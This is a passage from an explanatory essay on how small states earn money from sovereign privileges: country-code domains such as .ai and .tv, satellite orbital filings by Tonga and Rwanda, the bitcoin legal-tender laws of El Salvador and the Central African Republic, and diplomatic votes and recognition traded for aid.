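The number of owners who renewed doesn't affect the estimate, because the total could reach a million only if a new name, at the same price, replaced each one that lapsed. The estimate does assume that half the older names came due. Anguilla's technology minister, José Vanterpool, said that 4,850 names were due for renewal in November, according to The Peoples Tribune's *Anguilla’s .ai domain on track to surpass one million registrations*. At that rate every month, the estimate would fall to about $58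 million, so he may have been counting only some of the names due. The calculation also leaves out auctions of expired names, which earned about $84,000 in one week. Still, the reported income looks plausible.

Anguilla's .ai domain earned EC$196.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025* (2026). Monthly income peaked at EC$39.3 million in March and fell to EC$29.8 million by June. Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island reveal Trump's latest rebrand* (2026) puts the total through August at EC$244 million. July and August therefore brought in about EC$47 million together, a monthly average 40% below March's income. Even so, the government had collected 91% of its forecast for the year. This implies a forecast of about EC$268 million, which is 45% of the EC$597.4 million in total revenue projected in Anguilla Focus'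 *Anguilla’s 2026 Budget*.

In late September President Trump ordered American agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He can't take .ai away from Anguilla, but the order could make the domain less fashionable. Slovenia's .si domain gained 46,066 new names in about a month, compared with fewer than 2,000 in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s AI rename sends Slovenia’s .si domains to 20,000 in a day*. CircleID's *si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts* reports that new .si names outnumbered new .ai names by about ten to one at one registrar in the third quarter. But Vanterpool said .ai sales rose in September, and the median resale price of .ai names at the same registrar was 47% higher than in the first quarter. Much of the demand for .si may be speculative.

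Renewals are probably a bigger risk. The roughly 700,000 names bought in 2025 come due in 2027. Sherwood News gives a renewal rate of about 90%, which would bring the government $79 million from those names. Vanterpool's figure was 64.7%, which would bring in $57 million. He still expects total domain revenue to roughly double in 2027, when .ai expands into 32 internationalised versions. Anguilla puts much of the money into a sovereign wealth fund meant to cushion shocks such as hurricanes, which seems wise for income that depends heavily on foreign buyers.

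### Tuvalu kept its domain, but Niue lost control

Tuvalu made its first deal in 1998, with a start-up that became the exclusive seller of .tv names. Out-Law reported that the company promised Tuvalu at least $4 million a year for ten years and gave it a significant minority stake. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, bought the start-up for $45 million in 2001, according to Domain Incite's *GoDaddy wins .tv contract after Verisign blows off 20-year deal*.

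By the end of its contract, Verisign was paying Tuvalu $5 million a year. Customers were paying at least $25 million a year for about 500,000 .tv names, since an ordinary one retailed for around $50. Tuvalu received roughly a fifth of that retail revenue, while Anguilla gets 90% of the wholesale price. A fixed fee would have protected Tuvalu if demand had collapsed, but demand grew with online video. In 2019, Tuvalu's finance minister, Seve Paeniu, told the Washington Post that the agreement had "disadvantaged Tuvalu", as quoted in Domain Brothers' *Tuvalu Seeking To Capitalise On Online Video With .TV*.

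When Verisign's contract to run the .tv domain expired, Tuvalu's government put it out to tender. Verisign didn't bid, and GoDaddy, another American firm, won in December 2021 (Murphy 2022, *GoDaddy formally signs .tv registry contract*). The new terms are secret, but experts told The World (2022) that Tuvalu could earn up to $10 million a year. Tuvalu was able to change operators because IANA's records named a Tuvaluan ministry, not Verisign, as the domain's manager.

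Niue, a self-governing Pacific island of about 1,500 people in free association with New Zealand, was less fortunate. In 1997 IANA delegated .nu to a Massachusetts foundation connected with Bill Semich, an American magazine editor. Niue's leaders thought a domain mattered no more than an international dialling code, according to Abion's *The .nu Domain Debate* (2024). But "nu" means "now" in Swedish, and .nu became the third most popular domain ending in Sweden. It once had almost 500,000 names, more than 300 per resident of Niue, according to figures in cctld.ru's *Digital colonialism in action*.

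In 2013 the Swedish Internet Foundation, which runs Sweden's .se, took over Niue's .nu and agreed to pay the domain's American owner millions of dollars a year (Murphy, *Tiny island sues to take control of lucrative .nu*, 2018). Niue sued in Stockholm in 2018, demanding the domain and the profits, which its lawyer put at about $20 million. The district court first dismissed the claim because Niue lacked the legal capacity to bring it (RNZ, *Niue loses a legal battle for internet domain*, 2020). Sweden's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022 (Murphy, *Supreme Court allows fight for .nu to proceed*, 2022). Niue then lost the trial in March 2024. The court found that the foundation had followed the applicable rules and didn't need permission from Niue's government. Niue had to pay legal costs of about $250,000, or about $170 per resident.

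Keith Davidson, a former president of Internet New Zealand, told RNZ that Niue had never controlled the domain. That explains its weak position better than the terms of any lease do. IANA generally moves a domain only if the existing manager agrees or has seriously misbehaved. Niue has asked IANA to move the domain anyway, and Murphy thinks the request would need support from ICANN's committee of governments. Such requests stay confidential while IANA considers them.

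The New Zealand territory of Tokelau let a Dutch-run company, Freenom, give away most domain names ending in .tk. Freenom made money by placing advertisements on names that users had abandoned or that it had cancelled. By about 2020 there were some 25 million .tk names, among the most of any country code. Many belonged to people running phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Free names attracted abusers because they were easy to replace when blocked, and the abuse damaged .tk's reputation for other users. Meta sued Freenom in 2023. Freenom stopped taking new registrations that year and announced in 2024 that it was leaving the business.

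A .ai or .tv address works abroad without a licence from each country, although any government can block it within its own borders. The companies that operate these domains, Identity Digital and GoDaddy, are American, so an American court can also order either of them to disable a name even if the island's government objects.

### How a government files for an orbit

A satellite company can't file with the ITU directly. It has to find a government willing to submit the technical details, such as frequencies, orbits and the areas its signals will reach. The ITU publishes the filing, and other governments can object that the new signals would interfere with theirs. The filing government must then negotiate with those that filed earlier, which can take years. It then notifies the ITU of the final frequencies, and the ITU enters them in its master register.

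Satellite filing is first come, first served, which encourages governments to claim more than they need. Filing was free until 1999. By 2017 the fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros, according to *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu, 2018). These fees are very small compared with the cost of a satellite.

Deadlines are the main defence against hoarding. A government has seven years from filing to bring the frequencies into use. Since 2019, constellations, which are groups of satellites working together in lower orbits, have also had to meet milestones. Wright and Falle (2023) explain in *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching more than 1 million* that an operator must launch 10% of the satellites within two years of the first launch, half within five and all of them within seven. An operator that launches its first satellite at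 the end of the seven years after filing therefore has 14 years in total to finish. An operator that misses a milestone loses only part of its claim.

The ITU has been reluctant to accuse a government of lying about whether a satellite exists. Iran had claimed two positions for satellites called Zohreh-1 and Zohreh-2. The board that enforces the radio rules cancelled the Zohreh-1 claim on the grounds that the satellite had been out of operation for more than two years, and avoided saying that Iran had never launched it. The board suspected that Iran had kept the second position by passing off a series of other satellites as Zohreh-2, but it let Iran keep the claim and told it to share the frequencies with France and Saudi Arabia.

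The ITU has sometimes been firmer. After it began a campaign against unused claims in 2009, it and its member governments deleted the filings for 145 satellite networks, 45% of those it had investigated.

### Tonga claims sixteen positions

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays above one spot as the Earth rotates. In 1990 satellites using the same frequencies had to be at least two degrees apart, which left room for 180. On 23 March that year Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites, claimed sixteen of the best unoccupied positions over Asia and the Pacific.

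The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at INTELSAT, the intergovernmental body that dominated satellite communications. Nilson knew that INTELSAT had neglected to reserve orbital positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region (van Fossen 1999, *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*). He also knew that a government could file for positions without showing it had any money. In 1985, American regulators had cancelled his own company's permission to use two positions because it couldn't show it had enough capital.

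Nilson helped set up a company, Tongasat, as the kingdom's exclusive agent for fifty years. He and another American each owned 20%, and the king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, soon held the other 60%. They hoped to rent out each position for $2 million a year.

INTELSAT protested that Tonga was speculating in orbital positions. In June 1991 Tonga agreed with the ITU's registration board to give up ten positions and keep six. It soon added three more and became the world's sixth-largest holder of orbital positions. Galeriu finds no sign that Tongasat was ever penalized, since Tonga had followed the ITU's procedures exactly.

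The arrangement resembled an open ship registry, but van Fossen points out that an orbital filing is supposed to keep other satellites out, whereas a flag gives a ship no exclusive claim to any part of the sea.

Indonesia was the first to challenge Tonga's exclusive use of its orbital positions. In 1992 an Indonesian company moved an old satellite into one of them, and Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian signals. The two governments agreed to share the position but later disagreed about how long the agreement was meant to last. Eventually they adjusted their satellites so that both could stay.

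China put a satellite within one degree of another Tongan position in 1994. Tonga protested, as did Japan, whose new satellite was also close by. China then moved its satellite to a different Tongan position and began paying fees. The ITU could not remove either satellite, but Tonga's earlier filing gave it something to bargain with.

Tongasat's main tenant was Rimsat, a company based in Indiana and incorporated in Nevis that used cheap Russian satellites. When Rimsat fell behind on its payments, the Russians took over its two remaining satellites, which they controlled from their own ground station. They told Rimsat's customers to pay Moscow or lose service, and ignored an American court judgment against the seizure. Within weeks, Tongasat signed an agreement with the Russian-led organisation and cancelled Rimsat's leases. Tonga still held its filings, but neither it nor the American court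 could control the satellites.

Tonga's treasury gained little. Under a 1994 agreement the state was entitled to half of Tongasat's gross earnings. Tongasat paid $636,494 into a government trust fund that year and $492,106 the next, less than 5% of Nilson's early projections. By early 1998 only two positions held satellites that were bringing in fees, and the princess refused to explain how Tongasat divided its revenue with the government.

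### Rwanda and SpaceX

In October 2021 Rwanda announced that it had filed for 327,320 satellites in two constellations, Cinnamon-217 and Cinnamon-937. It had launched only one satellite, a small one in 2019. Francis Ngabo, the head of Rwanda's space agency, said the filing fitted the government's ambition to make space "a new frontier for our national development", according to The New Times.

Wright and Falle identify the French company E-Space as the firm behind Rwanda's filing. Its chief executive, Greg Wyler, spoke of at least 30,000 satellites, but its head of product development mentioned only a few thousand. In 2023 E-Space filed separately for 116,640 satellites through France. The trade newsletter Space Intel Report wrote in a headline that the Rwandan network was "no more".

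Rwanda's filing was an extreme case of a common practice. Governments filed for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022, when only about 8,000 were active. Wright and Falle suspect that some companies sought extra filings as a hedge, to impress investors or in the hope of selling the frequencies. Companies also filed through more than one country. OneWeb, which had 634 satellites in orbit, had filed for another 6,118 through Mexico, France and Britain.

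SpaceX is a more credible applicant, since it had already launched about 5,000 satellites when it filed through Tonga in October 2023. De Selding reports in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* that the filing covers 29,988 satellites at heights of 350 to 614 kilometres. They would use W-band, a range of very high frequencies. SpaceX has also filed through the United States, Norway and Germany, and Wright and Falle found it unclear why it wanted to use Tonga as well. The reason may be that rules and fees differ between countries.

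Under the seven-year rule, SpaceX has until October 2030 to bring the Tongan frequencies into use. The filing formally belongs to Tonga, so if the government withdrew it, SpaceX would have to apply through another country and would lose its place in the queue. But Tonga couldn't switch off a satellite, and SpaceX could still use its other filings. A small operator with only one filing would depend much more on the government that made it.

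A filing also doesn't give the operator permission to serve customers in other countries. Governments license the transmitters on their own territory, including the dishes and terminals that connect people to a satellite. In the 1990s, Tongasat's competitor Columbia Communications asked American regulators to refuse approval for ground stations that used Tonga's positions. SpaceX would need permission from every country where it wanted to sell the new service, and Tonga's own market is only about 100,000 people.

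## Bitcoin laws in El Salvador and the Central African Republic

A state also decides what counts as legal tender, the money people inside its borders may use to pay debts and taxes. Governments normally reserve that status for a currency issued by them or by a central bank they share with neighbours. El Salvador in 2021 and the Central African Republic in 2022 extended it to bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on a network of private computers and that no government backs. Neither country charged anyone for this, but both expected it to bring in foreign money, and the Central African government soon offered citizenship and land to attract it.

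### What legal tender does

Legal tender is money that a creditor has to accept for a debt. If the debtor offers it, the creditor can't refuse and then sue for non-payment. In many countries a shop may still turn down banknotes, because the customer doesn't owe anything until the sale takes place.

El Salvador's Bitcoin Law required businesses to accept bitcoin for goods and services unless they lacked the technology, as the IMF economists Kapsoli and Ponce explain in *El Salvador Selected Issues* (2025). People could pay taxes in it, and the state had to convert it into US dollars on demand. The dollar, which El Salvador had adopted as its currency two decades earlier, remained the unit for company accounts.

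These duties bound only people doing business in El Salvador, and a bank in Miami could still refuse bitcoin. Outsiders had more to gain from the offers that came with the law. Investors would pay no tax on their bitcoin profits. Foreigners who invested three bitcoin in the country, then about $140,000, would get residency, according to Freethink's *Bitcoin is now 'legal tender' in El Salvador*. In November 2021 the government also announced "Volcano bonds", which would pay 6.5% a year plus a dividend if bitcoin rose. Half the proceeds would buy more bitcoin, and the rest would pay for infrastructure, including a new "Bitcoin City". The government never issued the bonds or built the city.

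### A free wallet that few people used

President Nayib Bukele announced the plan in June 2021. Congress passed the law shortly afterwards, and it took effect on 7 September. Bukele argued that it would help the roughly 70% of Salvadorans without access to ordinary financial services, and make it cheaper for emigrants to send money home. The government launched a digital wallet called Chivo, which held both bitcoin and dollars and charged no fees. Everyone who signed up got $30 in bitcoin.

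The government spent roughly $200 million on the project in its first year or so, about 0.7% of GDP. Ayala (2026), in *Bitcóin en El Salvador*, cites an IMF estimate that emigrants might save $54 million a year if they sent some of their transfers through Chivo and bitcoin. The spending was therefore about four times the possible annual savings.

The best evidence on use comes from *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, by the economists Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten. The paper combines a nationally representative, face-to-face survey of 1,800 households in February 2022 with blockchain data covering all Chivo transactions. Use was low, concentrated in a small group and falling. *El Salvador’s Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*, from NBER, reports that more than 60% of the early downloaders had made no transaction after spending the free bitcoin, and another 20% hadn't spent it yet.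 The active users were mostly young, educated men who already had bank accounts. Privacy concerns were one of the main reasons others didn't use Chivo.

Few businesses adopted it either. Surveys at the project's peak found that 20% of firms accepted bitcoin and that customers used it for 4.9% of sales. In an October 2022 survey, almost 98% of businesses had never made a bitcoin sale. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, or use may have collapsed in between. Kapsoli and Ponce found no sign that officials punished businesses for refusing it.

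Salvadoran emigrants sent about 1.75% of their remittances through crypto wallets in the first year. *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years* (Muth, 2026) reports a share of 0.7% for the first seven months of 2026, or $41 million out of $5.9 billion. It is hard to imagine more favourable conditions for bitcoin than a legal duty to accept it, no fees and free money for every new user.

### The price of an IMF loan

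The IMF lends to governments that have trouble paying their bills. It advised El Salvador against using bitcoin as legal tender in November 2021, two months after the law took effect, but had little power over a government that wasn't borrowing from it. The IMF gained power as El Salvador's debts grew. In April 2024 the government sold a bond on which part of the interest would rise from 0.25% to 4% unless the government secured an IMF programme and kept passing the reviews, or its credit ratings improved. Refusing the IMF's terms would then have meant paying more interest on the bond as well as losing the loan.

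In February 2025 the IMF (2025) approved a loan to El Salvador of about $1.4 billion over 40 months, and expected other lenders to bring the total above $3.5 billion. El Salvador had to change the Bitcoin Law first, and its legislature did so in January. Under the amendments listed in the IMF (2025) staff report, private businesses may now refuse bitcoin, people can't pay taxes with it, the state no longer has to convert it into dollars, and the law no longer calls it a currency. Bitcoin keeps a kind of legal-tender status, but only where the recipient agrees to accept it, and people hardly need a law to trade in bitcoin by agreement.

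The government also promised to stop accumulating bitcoin and to leave the wallet business. By September 2026 it had handed majority ownership and control of the Chivo wallet to a private operator, but it kept a minority stake and custody of customers' assets. That month the IMF reached a preliminary agreement to release another $140 million, according to The Tico Times' *IMF Agrees to Unlock $140 Million for El Salvador After Bitcoin Reforms*.

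### Who is giving El Salvador bitcoin?

El Salvador promised to stop accumulating bitcoin, but its reported holdings have grown. IMF staff put the holdings of the government's bitcoin agency at about 6,070 coins in early 2025. *El Salvador no compra bitcoins, sino que recibe "donaciones privadas"* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the state had more than 7,764 by September 2026, worth about $627 million. Bukele's government kept announcing that it was buying one coin a day, and in November 2025 it announced a further purchase of $100 million worth.

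Those announcements account for nearly all of the increase. One coin a day for nineteen months makes about 570, and $100 million bought about 1,090 at November's price of roughly $92,000. The total is about 1,660 coins, compared with an actual rise of about 1,700.

In July 2025 an IMF spokesperson said the government was only moving coins between its own wallets, which could explain some of the early growth in one agency's holdings. In September 2026 the IMF attributed the new coins to private donations. *El Salvador Adds 38 Bitcoin as Donor Questions Grow* (Mann, 2026) reported that the country then added 38 more in the 38 days after that month's loan agreement, and that the rights group Cristosal demanded the donors' names. Donors could be paying for the government's daily purchases, but it would be a strange coincidence if they were independently giving one coin a day.

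If the IMF is right, unnamed people have given the state over $130 million in assets, valued at September's price. The IMF had paid out only about $230 million by then. Nobody outside the government can check whether the donors got anything in return.

The loan left El Salvador's dealings with foreign crypto firms largely unchanged. A Digital Assets Law of January 2023 exempts these firms from tax and lets them raise money from the public outside the ordinary securities rules. A separate regulator, CNAD, licenses them. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-pegged token, obtained a licence and announced in January 2025 that it would put its first physical headquarters in El Salvador. IMF staff asked for stricter supervision and better protection against money laundering, but also wrote that the opportunities from such investment "should be embraced". For a foreign company, the licence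 and the tax exemption are worth more than a rule that local businesses must accept bitcoin.

### The Central African Republic's law

The Central African parliament passed its bitcoin law on 21 April 2022, and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra signed it the next day, according to Central Banking's *Central African Republic launches crypto asset*. At the time, government troops and mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group were fighting rebels and committing atrocities against civilians. Fewer than 16% of people had electricity and fewer than 40% had a mobile subscription, so most couldn't have used a digital wallet.

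Most of what is known about the people behind the law comes from *Behind the Blockchain* (2025), an investigation by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research group in Geneva. It draws on public records, press reports and blockchain data because people in the country with inside knowledge were afraid to talk.

One possible motive was to get around French banks. According to minutes published by the news site Mondafrique, Central African and Russian officials discussed the problem in Sochi in 2017. Russia could not pay by bank transfer because Central African banks sent their transfers through accounts in France, so the two sides agreed on cash delivered by private jet. In 2022 Touadéra called cryptocurrency "the alternative to cash". But the law came five years after the meeting, and Russians could have sent bitcoin to Bangui, the capital, without the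 law. Legal-tender status would mainly have made it easier to spend the bitcoin openly once it arrived.

The regional central bank, which issues the CFA franc for the Central African Republic and five neighbours, immediately objected to the law, and regional officials warned that it broke the treaties behind the shared currency. The central bank also reaffirmed its ban on cryptocurrency, so a shopkeeper who accepted bitcoin as the law required would have struggled to deposit the proceeds in a bank.

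### Citizenship and land for Sango Coin

In July 2022 the Central African Republic's government launched Sango Coin, a digital currency aimed at foreigners. A buyer could get citizenship for $60,000 in cryptocurrency if he also held an equivalent amount of Sango Coin for five years. Electronic residency required holding $6,000 in Sango Coin for three years, and a plot of land required holding $10,000 for ten. The prospectus promised a "crypto city" and a "crypto island" in Bangui. Citizenship was much cheaper than in the Caribbean, but the buyer also took the risk that the coin would lose value over the five years.

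The Constitutional Court ruled in August that buying citizenship, electronic residency or land with cryptocurrency was unconstitutional. GI-TOC couldn't establish whether anyone had obtained citizenship through the scheme before or after the ruling. The government had hoped to sell 210 million coins within a year but sold about a tenth of them for less than €2 million, roughly what 35 people would have paid for citizenship.

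GI-TOC describes Nicolae Bogdan Buzaianu, a Swiss-Romanian businessman, as an architect of Sango. Swiss prosecutors have been investigating his activities in the Gambia after a complaint about illegal timber, but they hadn't charged him by December 2025. Émile Parfait Simb, a Cameroonian promoter of crypto schemes, held a government post and a diplomatic passport when the project began. A court in Benin has convicted him of internet fraud, and investors in several countries accuse him of swindling them. GI-TOC considers him influential but says his exact role is hard to determine.

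The Central African Republic's parliament revoked bitcoin's legal-tender status on 23 March 2023, under pressure from the regional economic community, the IMF and the World Bank. Accepting cryptocurrency became optional. A month later, the IMF's *Central African Republic* (2023) still urged the government to clarify how the crypto law fitted with the region's monetary rules.

### A meme coin and 122 plots of land

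The sale of national assets continued after the repeal. Despite the court's ruling on land, parliament passed a law in July 2023 allowing the government to turn rights over land, forests and minerals into digital tokens. Foreigners could register a company online, acquire mining titles through it and apply for a business visa on the same system. A referendum that month abolished presidential term limits and weakened the Constitutional Court.

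In February 2025 Touadéra announced a meme coin called $CAR, a token with no real use that people buy because it is getting attention online. A state minerals company launched it with an obscure private partner. Minutes before the launch, a wallet linked to the coin's anonymous developer bought 79.3% of the supply for about $16,600. The coin's total market value briefly exceeded $900 million, then fell by over 75%. A few early traders made large profits. GI-TOC couldn't tell whether these traders were connected to the president's circle, and it found no evidence that money from the coin had reached the national budget.

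In May 2025 the Central African government began selling 99-year concessions on 1,700 hectares near Bangui, payable in $CAR. By November it had sold 122 of the 5,900 plots for about $314 each, or $38,308 in all. Buyers may not resell until every plot is sold, which at that pace would take more than twenty years. Buyers need only an email address and some cryptocurrency, so the seller can't tell whether it is dealing with a person, a shell company or software. It is unclear whether a Central African court would treat the digital certificate as a title to land. Touadéra has since announced plans to sell mining rights in the same way.

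### Why the two laws failed at different speeds

In both countries, the president proposed the law and parliament quickly approved it. El Salvador's law lasted about forty months in its original form, and the Central African Republic's lasted eleven. The difference probably depended more on who could object than on how badly each law worked. The Central African Republic shares a currency and a central bank with five other countries, which could object under their treaties with it. El Salvador uses the dollar without any agreement that gives the United States a say over its money, so it could ignore criticism until it needed a loan.

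Even then, the IMF's power was limited. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that the IMF should have been stricter because El Salvador held about 15% of its foreign reserves in bitcoin. The Salvadoran state has at least kept a valuable asset, and its bitcoin office reports a paper gain of about $167 million. In the Central African case, the only people known to have made much money are the early traders in $CAR.

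### Did anyone abroad have to care?

Courts generally let each country define its own currency, much as they let it decide who its nationals are. This helps a foreign buyer very little, because a contract to pay dollars in New York still requires dollars. The Salvadoran law may have had some effect in the United States for a while, though. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states enact, defined money as a medium of exchange that any domestic or foreign government had authorised or adopted, so bitcoin arguably qualified once El Salvador adopted it. A 2022 amendment to the code excluded electronic currencies that were in use before a government adopted them, and many states have enacted it.

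A government can sell new legal forms because a company exists only if some state's law creates it. The Marshall Islands, for example, sells a legal form for DAOs, which are organisations run by software rules and token votes. Bitcoin already existed and had buyers worldwide, and its acceptance abroad never depended on El Salvador's government. The Central African Republic's Sango Coin did depend on a government, but few people wanted it, even with citizenship and land on offer.

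A poor state can offer the promoters of a private asset a tax exemption, a licence and an official address, and Tether evidently found these worth having. Other governments still decide what the licence allows in their markets. In the European Union, for example, only a bank or electronic-money institution authorised there may offer the public a new token pegged to the dollar, whatever licence the issuer holds in El Salvador.

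## Votes, recognition and diplomatic status traded for money

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. In *The Caucasian Wars Go Pacific* (2010), de Waal calculated that India had 44,000 times as many people as Nauru and Tuvalu combined, yet the two countries had twice as many votes. Tiny states also tend to be cheaper to win over. Nauru has little at stake in a border dispute in the Caucasus and can vote either way, whereas India has interests in most disputes and would want a lot in return for ignoring them.

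Most UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so someone who buys votes gets little more than a more favorable count. Recognition of a government or a territory can be worth more because it lasts until the state that gave it withdraws it.

### Telling a trade from an alliance

Governments give aid to their allies, and allies often vote alike, so a link between aid and votes is weak evidence that the votes were bought. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau receive American money and host American defence installations. They might well vote with Washington even if nobody tracked individual votes. In a trade, the money should be tied to a particular vote or act of recognition, and the seller should be willing to deal with the other side.

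In many cases, it is unclear whether a state traded its diplomatic support for money. Nauru agreed in June 2026 to open an embassy in Jerusalem, as Fiji and Papua New Guinea had already done. Papua New Guinea's prime minister may have had two motives. According to PINA's *Nauru's Jerusalem embassy move raises questions over Pacific diplomacy* (2026), he explained the choice by his country's Christian values but also hoped to draw on Israel's development experience.

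### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to look for vote-buying. From 1946 to 2001, they compared American aid to each developing country in its years on and off the council, allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends.

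A seat on the UN Security Council brought 59% more American aid on average, though the result is only weakly significant. The timing is more persuasive, because aid rose in the year a country was elected and fell back close to its old level after the term ended. Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years by how often the New York Times mentioned the council. Members gained nothing in the quietest third of years, but their aid rose by about 170% in the busiest third. A country can't plan its term to coincide with a war, so this pattern is hard to explain by the country's growing importance or better diplomacy. Kuziemko and Werker estimate the typical gain at $16 million a year, and at $45 million in a busy year.

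The 170% figure depends heavily on how the study treats countries that received nothing. It uses logarithms and counts zero aid as $1, so a move from nothing to a modest grant looks enormous. When Kuziemko and Werker left those cases out, the increase in busy years was about 40%, and members received about 40% less than usual in quiet years. Members still received more aid in busy years than in quiet ones, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

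The study also didn't test whether aid changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and most resolutions pass unanimously. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* later examined voting records from 1960 to 2015 and found that American allies that voted with the United States received more direct aid, while less friendly governments that did so received IMF loans. That suggests Washington bought votes from both groups but preferred not to be seen paying the less friendly governments.

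### Japan and the whaling votes

None of the small Pacific states sat on the Security Council in the years Kuziemko and Werker studied. They have more to sell in the International Whaling Commission, which any country can join for a modest fee and where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan has opposed the ban, while the United States, Britain and France have supported it. Researchers therefore know what each donor wants, as they rarely do elsewhere.

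Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, used voting records from 1991 to 2006 to compare the aid that each of these four donors gave a country before and after it joined Japan's side. Japanese aid didn't rise before a country joined, but was about $9 per resident higher a year after it joined and $18 higher from the second year on. For Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 each would be roughly $1.3 million a year. Nauru, which voted with Japan every time in 2005 and 2006, would have received less than $200,000 a year at that rate.

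The countries with the most influence on the Japanese result were Antigua, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia, the same five that sell citizenship. The estimate could therefore be a poor guide to what Japan would pay a larger country. Anti-whaling donors gave these new supporters of Japan less money, but aid from those donors had started falling three or four years earlier, so Dippel couldn't clearly tell whether the lower aid was a punishment or part of that decline. Countries losing Western aid may have looked for another donor.

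In 2006 Japan's side won a vote on a declaration criticising the commission, but it never came close to the two-thirds majority needed to lift the ban. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Nauru changes sides between Taipei and Beijing

Beijing and Taipei each refuse diplomatic relations with a country that recognises the other, so a small state has two bidders for its recognition. Nauru recognised Taiwan in 1980, switched to Beijing in 2002, returned to Taiwan in 2005 and switched to Beijing again in January 2024.

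In July 2002 Nauru's president, René Harris, was on leave in Australia for eye treatment. He told his cabinet that he was flying to Hong Kong to have clothes made. He then phoned the acting president to say that China had promised financial help if Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China. According to unnamed officials cited by Taipei Times (2002), the cabinet refused to endorse the deal. Harris went ahead anyway. Press reports put the Chinese offer at about $130 million in aid and debt relief.

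The anthropologist Julia Morris, who did fieldwork on Nauru, describes how Taiwan competed with China for the island's recognition in the Walsh School of Foreign Service's *China-Taiwan Dollar Diplomacy Signals Worrying Futures Ahead for Nauru*. When Nauru returned to recognizing Taiwan in 2005, Taiwan paid what the island owed to stranded phosphate workers from Kiribati and Tuvalu. It later helped rescue the national airline and paid each government minister a monthly stipend, which gave ministers a personal reason to stay with Taiwan.

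Before the 2024 switch, Nauru asked Taiwan for about A$125 million (US$83 million) to cover income lost when Australia's asylum centre temporarily closed. An unnamed Taiwanese diplomatic source told Focus Taiwan that Taiwan was still looking for partners to share the cost when Nauru cut ties. Another unnamed Taiwanese official said China was offering $100 million a year, according to DW's *Nauru cuts diplomatic ties with Taiwan in favor of China*, which would be nearly half of Nauru's government revenue. Both figures come from Taiwan, which had reason to make the switch look as if it was only about money, and Nauru declined to comment.

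The switch has lasted so far. In May 2026 the government told its officials to follow Beijing's position on Taiwan strictly, according to PINA's *Nauru orders officials to strictly follow One-China Policy* (2026). (Nauru restored its traditional name, Naoero, that July, as CNA's *太平洋島國諾魯恢復傳統國名 正式更名瑙埃羅共和國* (2026) reported.)

### What Russia paid for Abkhazia and South Ossetia

After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and looked for other governments to do the same. In December 2009, Nauru became the fourth country to recognise them. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Nauru had asked Moscow for $50 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Tiny Pacific Island of Nauru Recognizes Abkhazia*. A South Ossetian envoy dismissed this as "rumors" in The Moscow Times' *South Ossetia Wins Nauru's Recognition*.

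The sums reported afterwards were much smaller. De Waal writes that Russia gave $9 million to repair Nauru's port, while The Independent's *Why are a South Pacific island and a former Soviet state so cosy?* puts the payment at $10 million. Nauru had recognised Kosovo the year before, although Russia opposed recognition. De Waal notes that no other country had recognised all three territories, so it is hard to see a principle behind Nauru's choices. Nauru withdrew its recognition of Kosovo in 2019.

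Georgia responded by sending Tuvalu medical supplies worth about $12,000, and reportedly helped to pay for Tuvalu's mission to the UN. In September 2010 Tuvalu was one of 50 countries that voted for a Georgian resolution on refugees, while Nauru was one of 17 that voted against it. Most of the other 49 supporters presumably voted for it without being paid, so Tuvalu may have done so too, although the gift looks like a payment. The gift didn't secure lasting support, since Tuvalu recognised both regions in 2011, though it withdrew the recognition in 2014.

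Nauru's recognition changed little for the Abkhazians. Only a few UN members have recognised Abkhazia, and most border officers still don't accept its passport.

### Sponsoring a deep-sea mining company

Private firms can also use a state's membership of an international organisation. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country owns the seabed beyond national waters. A company that wants to mine there under the treaty needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. The sponsor vouches for the company and must supervise it.

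Developing countries have an advantage here. When a company sponsored by a rich country applies for an area, it generally has to survey enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority reserves half for developing countries and the companies they sponsor. Canada can't sponsor a company in a reserved area, but The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has access to one between Hawaii and Mexico through a Nauruan subsidiary, which signed its exploration contract in 2011.

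Nauru worried that it might have to pay for environmental damage, and its questions led the Authority to ask for a legal opinion. The seabed judges of the Law of the Sea Tribunal answered in 2011 that a sponsor must supervise the company carefully but isn't automatically liable for damage the company does. They held poor countries to the same duty of care as rich ones because they didn't want companies to pick sponsors "of convenience", the way shipowners pick flags. Nauru, with 11,000 people, will still struggle to inspect machinery four kilometres under the sea.

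In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, and the Authority missed the deadline. Only a member state could invoke the clause, so the company needed a state sponsor, not just money, to put this pressure on the Authority.

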